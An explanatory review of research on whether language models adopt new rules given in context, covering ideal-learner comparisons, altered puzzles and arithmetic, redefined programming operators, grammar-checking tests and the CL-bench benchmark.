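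In the main test, a hidden program turns one string of ones and zeros into another. The model sees up to eight examples and predicts the output for a new string. The ideal learner was right 98% of the time after four examples and 100% after five. The language models averaged 62% after eight, although the best got 92%. On the tasks they solved, models typically needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal learner.

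The errors suggest that the models often copied outputs from the prompt. Overall, 41% of wrong answers matched one of these outputs, and with eight examples, 70% did. Almost half of all wrong answers had the wrong length.

Additional examples turned a wrong answer from the models into a right one 13,702 times, but they also turned a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times, about one loss for every two gains. The ideal learner had one loss for every nine gains. Its losses all came at the first or second example, and it recovered every time. An ideal learner can lose a right answer because a wrong program may also fit the early examples and briefly seem the most likely. Once every remaining program gives the same answer, another correct example can't change it.

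Further training after pretraining seemed to make this instability worse. In one model family, the base model lost right answers 9 times, the instruction-tuned version 39 times and the reasoning version 54 times. In another, the figures were 35, 60 and 69. The instruction-tuned PaLM models also had more trouble with flipped labels, but these two families are too few to establish a general effect.

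Ozelim and Zenil also compared the models' probabilities with the ideal learner's. Of the 46 models that reported probabilities, 45 were further from the ideal learner than they would have been by giving zero, one and "end of output" equal chances at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol was among them, although it answered 86% of the questions correctly. But the prompt did not describe the machine or its bias toward short programs, so a model could reason well from different assumptions and still get a poor score.

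The ideal learner was also not optimal for the test data. In a second task, predicting an output one symbol at a time, the models and the ideal learner disagreed mostly about when the output would end. Ozelim and Zenil had chosen a test set that included longer outputs. When the ideal learner gave at least a 50% chance that an output would end, only 20% did, and the models' average estimate was 24%. On the choice between zero and one alone, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than giving each an equal chance. The copying and the lost answers are stronger evidence of a problem because they depend less on the choice of starting assumptions.

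### Compared with people

People also have trouble finding rules from examples. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with human results on 112 rules. The learner sees small groups of objects that differ in size, colour and shape. For each group, the learner decides which objects fit an invented word such as "wudsy", then sees the right answers. Some rules, such as "blue or small", depend only on the object itself, while others, such as "the only medium-sized object", depend on the rest of the group.

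The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner had already seen many examples. The Bayesian model combines logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" into candidate rules and weighs them by the evidence. Its settings were fitted to human answers.

| | Rules about the object | Rules about the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
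| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

On the simpler rules, both language models did better than the average person, but a model can score well without finding the rule. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, the stated rule matched GPT-4's own labels about 96% of the time, both for rules about the object and for rules about the group. By the end, GPT-4 had found a correct version of 44% of the rules about the object and none of the rules about the group, compared with 82% and 23% for the Bayesian model.

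GPT-4 often listed features of the objects that had fitted the rule so far. When the rule was "blue or small", it gave "small (triangle or rectangle)", which matched only 70% of the labels it had seen. Such lists can work well when the objects have only three sizes, three colours and three shapes. They would be less useful for new kinds of objects, where "not a circle" still gives an answer but "triangle or rectangle" may not.

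Loo and colleagues had no usable record of the rules people thought they were following, so the comparison with people covers only labels. Asking GPT-4 to state a rule also slightly lowered its accuracy. Newer models may state better rules, but researchers would still need to check whether a model that gives correct labels also states a correct rule.

### Learning a rule or selecting one

Examples can improve a model's answers without teaching it a rule. A 2022 study by Min and colleagues, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that examples with random labels worked almost as well as examples with correct labels. The model seems to have used the examples to identify the kind of task, then answered from its training.

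Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples usually makes a model reproduce more memorised training data, and that the effect is strongest when the examples have no labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with memorisation. The correlation doesn't prove that memorisation caused the improvement, but it is a good reason for caution about results on public datasets. Invented labels and newly generated tasks reduce the problem.

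Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from examples. They describe this as identifying a task more than learning it. Their proof, like Xie and colleagues', covers only tasks from the training mixture.

For an ideal learner, there is no sharp line between the two, because it can adapt to any task with a positive prior weight, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out. If the true rule has weight w, the learner's averaged prediction gives the data at least w times the probability that the rule does. The total cost of not knowing the rule in advance is therefore limited:

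extra loss ≤ log₂(1/w) bits

A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. If it gives a rule a prior weight of one in a thousand, its loss over the whole sequence is at most about 10 bits more than the rule's own loss. For a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most about 20 bits. If the predictor gives some weight to every short program, selecting one of them can amount to learning a rule that no one has used before. The transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) did something similar on a small scale when they predicted unseen linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

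In practice, examples are enough when the model assigns the new rule some probability and the examples rule out more familiar rules. Flipped sentiment labels conflict with the labels' usual meanings, so they need more evidence than arbitrary labels such as foo and bar. A list in which the labels Baz and Rud alternate fails because it also fits the simple rule that labels alternate, however long the list gets. Shuffling the order would help more than adding examples.

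Training on more unusual tasks might make a model more likely to adopt new rules. According to the theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a training mix with more weight on rare tasks helps a model pick the right task at test time, especially when the test differs from training. But when training data is limited, the same mix makes the model worse at generalising to tasks and sequences it has not seen.

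## Familiar problems with one stated rule changed

A model that sees flipped labels has to work out the new rule before it can follow it. Stating the rule in words removes that step. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests around stated rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. Each test keeps the method of a familiar task but changes a condition that people usually take for granted.

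One task is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. In 27 + 35, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the units digit is 3 and 1 is carried. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that reverts to base 10 gives 62. Some sums, such as 21 + 34 = 55, have the same answer in both bases because neither column reaches nine. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, and a test has to leave them out because they can't show which base the model used.

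Another task uses "ThonPy", an invented version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. Item 1 of the list a, b, c is therefore a, rather than b as in Python. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting places, and the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal. Moving a knight to f3, a common first move, is now illegal because that knight starts on f1 and can reach only e3 or g3.

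Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 almost always did worse on the altered version of a task than on the ordinary one. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from near-perfect to near zero. But some of the models' skill carried over, since most altered scores were still better than chance and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one.

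A model might fail an altered task because it missed the changed condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question that depends on the same condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 28 is 30, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 29. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so many of its errors came from failing to apply a condition it could state or use in a simple case. When a weaker model failed the check, its low score on the main task was harder to interpret.

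In a drawing task, GPT-4 had to write code that drew an object upside down, along with a line at the top of the picture. It placed the line correctly for a flipped picture but often drew the object upright.

Including up to 16 solved sums in the prompt improved GPT-4's performance in base 9, but its accuracy levelled off well below its base-10 level. All four models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

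### Edits that make the usual solution wrong

Later models write long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that this often made them worse at handling a changed condition, even though it should give them more chances to notice the change. Its test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, each edited so that the well-known solution no longer works. The mathematics problems come from AIME, an American competition, and MATH500, a standard test set. A language model proposed 1,100 edits to these problems, and a second model and a human checker kept 84.

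One of three failures that Jang and colleagues describe is interpretation overload, in which a model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In the original Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, a population grows as each pair breeds. The edited version has a "permanently infertile" pair, so the population never changes. One reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growing sequence.

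Input distrust occurs when a model treats part of its prompt as a mistake. One prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Partial attention to instructions means that a model acts on some conditions and overlooks others. For example, one puzzle describes 12 coins, a balance and a rumour that one coin is heavier, but states that all the coins are identical. A model with this failure might still plan weighings to find the heavy coin.

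The table compares models that answer without long reasoning to their reasoning counterparts. Where only one name appears, the table compares the same model with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 45.8% → 42.5% | 40.9% → 34.8% | 30.2% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
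| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 45.6% → 39.7% | 47.0% → 38.0% | 54.0% → 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are within the margins of error of about three to eight points, but the drops for the two Qwen3 models are far larger than those margins.

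Jang and colleagues prefer a different score, which counts only responses that seem to have understood the altered condition. Reasoning models usually did worse on this score too. However, a language model decided which responses to count by comparing their first 15 paragraphs with the correct solution. Those paragraphs may contain all of a short answer, including its conclusion, but only the start of a long chain of thought. The filter is therefore likely to favour models that don't reason at length, so plain accuracy is the safer measure.

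The mathematics scores have another problem, because some of the answer keys are wrong. One sample problem asks for every x, other than 1, that satisfies:

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

The paper includes only six sample mathematics problems, and two of them have wrong answer keys. One key lists 3 and −1 as solutions, but −1 makes the denominator zero. The other gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can equal 1/84. Careful solvers lose the most marks to such errors, so the table may exaggerate how much reasoning hurts performance in mathematics. The puzzles have simpler answers and are better evidence.

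To track contamination from the old solution, Jang and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and measured the share that resembled the old solution more than the new one. When reasoning models got the answer wrong, this share rose as the reasoning went on. Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%. But it also cut accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so long reasoning helps solve hard problems but can also lead the model back to a familiar answer. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, since OpenAI's o4-mini improved on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% at low reasoning effort to 38.5% at high effort.

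### Programs with redefined operators

Running a program by hand is a stricter test, because exact rules determine each step and every later step depends on it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models the complete rules of a small language similar to C and asked them to predict the final value of every variable in a program.

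In one condition, familiar operators exchange meanings. A plus sign means subtraction, an asterisk means division, "less than" means "greater than", and so on. Take this two-line program:

x = 9 + 3
y = x * 2

Under the ordinary rules, x is 12 and y is 24, while under the swapped rules, x is 6 and y is 3. A model that follows the swapped rules on the first line but reverts to the ordinary rules on the second gets 6 for x and 12 for y.

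In another condition, the operators keep their ordinary functions but are written with unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script. The model has to look up what each symbol does, but it has no strong competing meaning from training. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether the models could match formal rules to descriptions in words. Most did so almost perfectly, so trouble with the notation can't explain most of the failures.

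The short programs, which people wrote, have a median of 19 lines and take about 20 steps to run. The long ones, which software generated at random, have a median of 794 lines and take about 190 steps. For three of the strongest models, the table gives the percentage of programs on which each model got every final value right.

| Model | Short, ordinary | Short, new symbols | Short, swapped | Long, ordinary | Long, new symbols | Long, swapped |
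|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 82 | 71 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 | 69 | 49 | 26 |

On short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well when the operators swapped meanings as when they kept their usual ones, but weaker models did not. A 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning fell from 88% to 2% after the swap. Scores could also depend heavily on the notation used to write the rules. The table's figures come from a notation with fairly large steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same swapped rules in a notation that breaks every computation into its smallest steps, QwQ-32B's score on short programs fell from 71% to 7%.

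A chain of thought did not solve the problem for models without special training in reasoning. On short programs with standard operators, it raised the score of one such model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 29% to 75%. With swapped operators, the model scored 4% without a chain of thought and 3% with one. It apparently still applied the usual rules when it wrote out the steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with long programs, where a small tendency to revert has more chances to spoil the result. Suppose a model keeps to the swapped meanings with probability 0.998 at each step. It will get through 20 steps without a slip about 96% of the time, but through 190 steps only 68% of the time. Gemini scored 69% on ordinary long programs, so slips at this rate over 190 steps would reduce its score to roughly 47% with swapped operators. It actually scored 26%, so either reversion becomes more likely as the program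 goes on or the size of these programs causes other errors.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model reverted to the familiar rule. When asked to write out every step of a short program and every rule it used, in the same notation, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 25% of the time. Its score was the same with ordinary, swapped and unfamiliar operators, so the difficulty came from the length and precision of the answer.

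Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, kept answers as short as possible by asking models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. With swapped operators, for instance, an asterisk means division, so putting a zero after it stops the program. Open models designed for coding or reasoning still did especially poorly with both swapped operators and new symbols, so long answers can't fully explain their failures.

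The strongest models Thimmaiah and colleagues tested date from 2025. Their successes show that a reasoning model can apply a changed rule throughout a short program, even when the rule redefines the plus sign. Their failures on long programs are weaker evidence about models from late 2026, which may well do better.

### Whether altered problems are simply harder

Many researchers take these gaps as evidence that models recall solutions instead of reasoning. Wu and colleagues argued that models can do both, since a model that only recalled would not do better than chance on most altered tasks. They also acknowledged that the gaps may arise because the altered tasks are harder. For example, base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the usual key and then convert it.

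Difficulty doesn't explain all the results, however. The models in Wu and colleagues' study added better in base 16 than in base 11, although base 16 has more unfamiliar digits. Practice is a likelier explanation, because base 16 is common in computing. The unfamiliar program symbols are a better control for difficulty, because looking up a new symbol should take at least as much work as looking up a new meaning for a plus sign. The new symbols also take up about twice as many tokens. Yet on short programs, GPT-5-mini lost 5 points with new symbols and 20 with swapped operators. The extra 15 points suggest that the operators' usual meanings interfered. On long programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 points with new symbols and 43 with swapped operators, so added difficulty probably matters there too.

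Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested the objection by making famous puzzles easier. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of three from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so no colour can take over. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the purple and yellow counts equal, so those chameleons can meet in pairs until all the chameleons are maroon.

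They made 97 puzzles trivial in this way. For 64 of them, they also wrote a version with the same easy logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives scores on those 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Made trivial | Trivial, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
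| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model Malek and colleagues tested on these versions did better in the new setting than with the familiar wording, which is hard to explain if the trivial puzzles are difficult in themselves. The new wording may have been easier for models to follow because language models drafted it, though people checked and edited the drafts. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gained only five points, or about three puzzles, and on this set it did slightly better on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. On all 97 puzzles, its score still fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the trivial versions.

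The same problem can occur even when the final answer is correct. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but its solution missed that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. It adapted the argument for the original puzzle and concluded that nothing ruled out a single colour. Malek and colleagues found material wrongly carried over from the original problem in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, including six with correct final answers.

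### Whether people do better

People rely on memory too. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) explains that the chess variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank before each game because serious players memorize openings. A player facing an unfamiliar starting position will probably think longer and make more mistakes, much as a model might.

Wu and colleagues expected people to adapt given enough time, but did not test anyone. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, using 25 well-known puzzles, 149 variants of them and 11 models. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. This suggests that people handle small changes to familiar puzzles better than those models did. It doesn't show whether people would also do better with swapped operators or unusual number bases, where an untrained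 person might give up long before a model would stop.

A person can also adopt a rule but apply it slowly, as when someone takes a minute to add 27 and 35 in base 9 and correctly gets 63. A model can take more time by writing a longer chain of thought, so if time were the only obstacle, more reasoning should remove it. That may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs. The Qwen3 models, however, had plenty of time to reason on ReasoningTrap and often used it to justify abandoning the stated condition.

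### Whether the change looks like a mistake

A small change to a famous problem can easily look like a typing error. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a condition in each. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, but the question is still how long they will take to meet. The expected answer is that they never meet. A teacher might reasonably suspect a mistake and answer the original question.

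OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the original problems and 30% on the altered ones. When Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally, o1's score on the altered problems rose to 41%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. DeepSeek R1's rose only from 23% to 26%. Jang and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-32B. The best of their three hints, a statement that the problem had no errors, raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals.

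If the models had simply been correcting apparent errors, a clear statement that there were none should have helped much more. The statement also made some models less accurate on the original problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 21% to 32% on Yan and colleagues' altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals. Models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they disputed the meaning of "fair" and gave no definite answer.

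In ordinary use, the best response to the car problem would say that the cars never meet and add that they would meet in 2.3 hours if they were driving towards each other. A model that answers the original question without saying so gives the user no chance to correct the misunderstanding.

The typing-error defence is much weaker for the other tests. A request for addition in base 9 is plainly deliberate, and so is a full set of formal rules for a programming language in which every plus sign means minus.

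## New rule systems written out in full

Some tests give the model a whole system of rules that it has not seen before, such as a made-up grammar, the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a fictional fleet of drones. Training often supplies no competing rule, so the model is less likely to revert to what it learned than when a test swaps only the meaning of a plus sign in a programming language. But it has to find the relevant rules among many others and combine them correctly.

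### Checking strings against a grammar

A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. This one has three rules:

- S → A S
- S → y
- A → x

Every string starts as S, and each rule lets the symbol on its left become whatever is on its right. The string "x x y" is valid because the rules build it in five steps: S becomes A S, then x S, then x A S, then x x S, then x x y. The string "x y x" is invalid, but proving this requires ruling out every possible way to build it. The proof is short here because an S stays at the end of the string until the second rule turns it into y, so every valid string ends in y.

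In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues put a grammar in the prompt and asked eight language models whether the grammar could produce a given string. They randomly generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that turn one symbol into two, and tested strings of up to 50 symbols. There are so many possible grammars that a model is very unlikely to have seen any of these in training. The prompt has no solved examples, so the model has to work from the stated rules alone.

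The work grows quickly with the length of the string. A standard method takes every stretch of the string, from shortest to longest, tries every way of splitting it in two, and checks whether the rules can combine the two parts. There are 20 splits in a string of 5 symbols and 20,825 in a string of 50. Checking each split against 500 rules could take about 10 million comparisons for the longer string, although many would be trivial.

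Petty and colleagues gave equal weight to valid and invalid strings, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. The other five models scored between 47% and 55%.

Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules, so going from 5 rules to 50 lowered it about as much as going from 50 to 500. In a regression, a tenfold increase in rules lowered o3's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Near 500 rules, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

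These prompts are short compared with the amount of text the models can process. The task is difficult because the rules depend on each other. A model can't determine in advance which rules a string will need, or in what order, so it has to search through combinations of them.

### From working to guessing

GPT-4.1-mini solved a five-symbol string much as in the example above. It tried the possible splits, applied one rule three times in a row and ignored the rules it didn't need. On harder problems, models often made mistakes partway through or switched to a method that could not work. A small model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning rejected one string for lacking the symbol t27, which was not in the grammar. The string happened to be invalid, so the answer counted as correct.

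To measure how often models changed method, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each chain of thought from the three GPT-4.1 models as a full derivation or proof, or as an appeal to loose clues such as the length of the string. GPT-5 agreed with human readers on 83% of a sample of 62. The share of full derivations and proofs peaked at short string lengths and then fell quickly.

The amount of text the models wrote followed a similar pattern. The length of their reasoning peaked for strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols and then declined, although the models were nowhere near their output limit. Petty and colleagues call this decline "quiet quitting". A model that keeps using a sound method should write more as the strings get longer.

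OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two models the switch to guessing is an inference from token counts. It seems unlikely that they used fewer tokens because they had found quicker proofs, since their accuracy was falling as well.

The models seem to fail mainly because they make errors or take shortcuts during a long search. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the failures well, since the models could describe a correct method, and fine-tuning two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers made no significant difference to their accuracy. Reversion can't explain them either, because random symbols such as t27 have no usual meaning to revert to.

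The study came out in July 2026 but tested the models in April and May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Checking strings against a grammar is also a textbook problem in computer science, so a model that succeeds may be applying a method it learned in training to new rules. That would still count as rule adoption, but the model would not have had to invent the method. A model that can run code could also write a short program to do the search, and would then only need to copy the rules correctly.

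### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to address the more basic question of whether models can follow new rules at all. The title refers to a well-known criticism of language models, which in its strong form holds that their output reflects only surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear near each other.

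To test this, Zimmerman and colleagues described fictional languages in plain English, without example sentences. The languages combine features that are rare in real languages with some that no real language has, so following the usual patterns of text often leads to the wrong output. A model that gets the output right must therefore have used the description.

The preprint covers three groups of rules. The first tested whether a model used material from the prompt as instructed or merely repeated it because it was there. The second required the model to disregard similarities in meaning that would normally guide its word choice. The third required it to translate text into a language that looks very different but preserves the relationships within the original.

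The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction tuning, and Qwen, run both with and without a chain of thought. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. The tasks were hard and the models varied widely, but some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues take this as evidence of abstraction, in the sense that the models represented the meaning of the instructions. They call it an existence proof and do not claim that the models understand language as people do. A few exact translations are strong evidence for that limited claim, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance or by following common word patterns.

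But an existence proof doesn't measure reliability, since a model that followed a rule in 5 of 50 outputs could support the argument and still be useless as a translator. The evidence also doesn't show how new the rules were to the models. A strange language can combine familiar operations, such as reordering or replacing words, and a model may have learned each separately in training. The model would still be adopting a new rule, but this would fit the view that new rules work when they are built from procedures the model already has.

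### CL-bench

Grammars make it easy to control difficulty, but they don't much resemble the documents people give models at work. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built a more realistic test called CL-bench. Its 500 contexts include the legal system of a fictional country, the rules of new games, programming languages with invented syntax, product manuals and sets of experimental data. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks about these contexts and 31,607 yes-or-no questions, called rubrics, for grading the answers. Preparing each context with its tasks and rubrics took about 20 hours. About half the tasks come in sequences, where a later task depends on the solution to an earlier one.

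One context is the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998, in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with "force_launch_override", a command that isn't in the manual. Under its instructions, the model must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented commands. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the override, but its alternative left out the required command for requesting airspace and didn't fill in the drone or the destination, so it passed only two of the four rubrics.

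A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, so the scores are much lower than the share of individual rubrics passed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, uses the same measure. GPT-5.1 graded all the answers, including its own. To check for bias, Dou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade answers, and each model's grades matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time.

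### Keeping the answers out of training

A benchmark of new rules is useful only if the models haven't already learned them. The experts therefore invented material, changed real material (for example, by altering a scientific definition or a historical event), or chose material that was very recent or specialised. Changed material can conflict with what the model learned in training, while a fully invented system may not. The published results don't separate the three kinds of material, so they can't show whether a conflicting rule is harder to adopt than one that is merely unfamiliar.

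As a check, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, the best model in their tests, 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts. It solved 0.9% of them.

This shows that the tasks depend on the contexts, but it is weaker evidence that the contexts contain new knowledge. Without the drone manual, a model would have no source for the command names, even if it had learned everything about flying drones in training. One sample rubric requires the production budget of a Star Wars film "as stated in Source 1". A model may well have learned the budget in training, but it has to read Source 1 to find the figure given there. Some tasks may therefore test careful reading more than the adoption of a new rule.

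### Which rules are hardest

Dou and colleagues tested ten models from late 2025 or earlier, all with reasoning switched on. On average, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. It often failed to follow chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke explicit constraints in the context.

The table gives the results for the four types of context.

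| Type of context | Typical task | Average input, in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional legal system | 8,300 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule systems | Analyse a position in a new game | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures | Fix a fault with the help of a manual | 8,500 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Data and simulations | Find a law in experimental data | 16,700 | 18.1% | 12% |

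Scores on rule systems vary widely around the average. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. On mathematical formalisms, most models solved fewer than 15%. A regulation often requires the model to find the right provision and apply it, while a mathematical system may require a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last, much like the grammars in RELIC.

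Models' performance depends more on what they have to do than on the subject. Tasks that ask for legal advice concern law, as the regulation tasks do, but they require the model to work out who the parties are, weigh the evidence and reach a judgement. Models did much worse on these tasks than on regulations, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max.

Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a law from data is harder than applying a stated one. The average results support this, with scores in the last row of the table about six points below the others, but that gap probably overstates how much harder it is to infer a rule than to apply one. The last row combines different kinds of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments,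 where the task may be to act within a complicated system rather than to infer a law. The contexts in this group are also the longest on average, and every model did worse with longer contexts.

No people took the test, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 76% is due to a weakness in the models and how much to the difficulty of satisfying every rubric.

### What goes wrong

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in failed answers into four types. An answer can contain more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

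| Error | GPT-5.1 | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55.3% | 55.3% to 66.3% |
| Used the context incorrectly | 61.5% | 60.0% to 66.0% |
| Broke a formatting instruction | 35.3% | 33.0% to 45.8% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 0.3% to 3.3% |

Models with higher overall scores tended to ignore the context less often than weaker models, but they misused it about as often. Noticing a rule and applying it correctly so seem to be partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with both in the drone answer, since it mentioned the relevant airspace error code in its explanation but left the airspace command out of the workflow.

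None of the four error types isolates reversion to old rules. If a context redefines a scientific term and the model uses the ordinary definition, the error could count as ignoring the context or as misusing it. A model that overlooked a paragraph would get the same labels. The figures show that models often fail to follow new rules, but not how often they fail because they revert to the old ones.

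More reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Kimi K2 gained the most, at 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing or did worse on several groups of tasks. Extra reasoning tended to help more when the context was long.

### Longer contexts

Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but 5% to 10% of tasks with contexts of more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best, solving 16.2% of the tasks with the longest contexts.

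The paper's figures for input length are inconsistent. Its dataset summary gives a maximum input of 65,000 tokens, but the main text describes a drop of more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between contexts of "0-15K" and "120K+". A likely explanation is that the main text counts characters. English text has about four characters per token, so 15,000 characters would be about 4,000 tokens and 120,000 would be about 30,000. These numbers almost exactly match the limits of the shortest and longest groups in the paper's appendix, which uses tokens. If the main text does count characters, the results don't show how the model performs at 120,000 tokens.

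The decline also doesn't prove that length is the cause, because long contexts probably contain more rules, more exceptions and harder tasks. A cleaner test would keep the rules and the task the same and add irrelevant text. RELIC's prompts are short by comparison, yet accuracy still collapses as rules are added. The two tests suggest that the number of rules a model has to combine may matter as much as the length of the context.

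### Requirements the question leaves out

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the failures on CL-bench. In the paper's own run, GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual rubrics but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. Many of its answers were nearly right, and in 281 tasks it missed just one rubric.

An answer can have the right content and still break the local rules it has to follow. Suppose a user asks a model to record any problems in a stream of numbered events, and a rule elsewhere in the context requires the log to include the exact words "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a number is missing. If the model reports a missing number but leaves out those words, the content is right but the log is wrong.

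Three quarters of the failed rubrics in the 281 near misses concerned local rules of this kind. Such rules make up 55.4% of the rubrics in the whole benchmark. Another 22.6% concern content, and the researchers' two classifiers disagreed on the remaining 22.0%. Almost all the local rules can be traced to the context, but only 23.3% can be worked out from the user's question. GPT-5.1 satisfied 81% of the rubrics about checks and special cases, 68% of those about the order of items and 66% of those that require an exact phrase.

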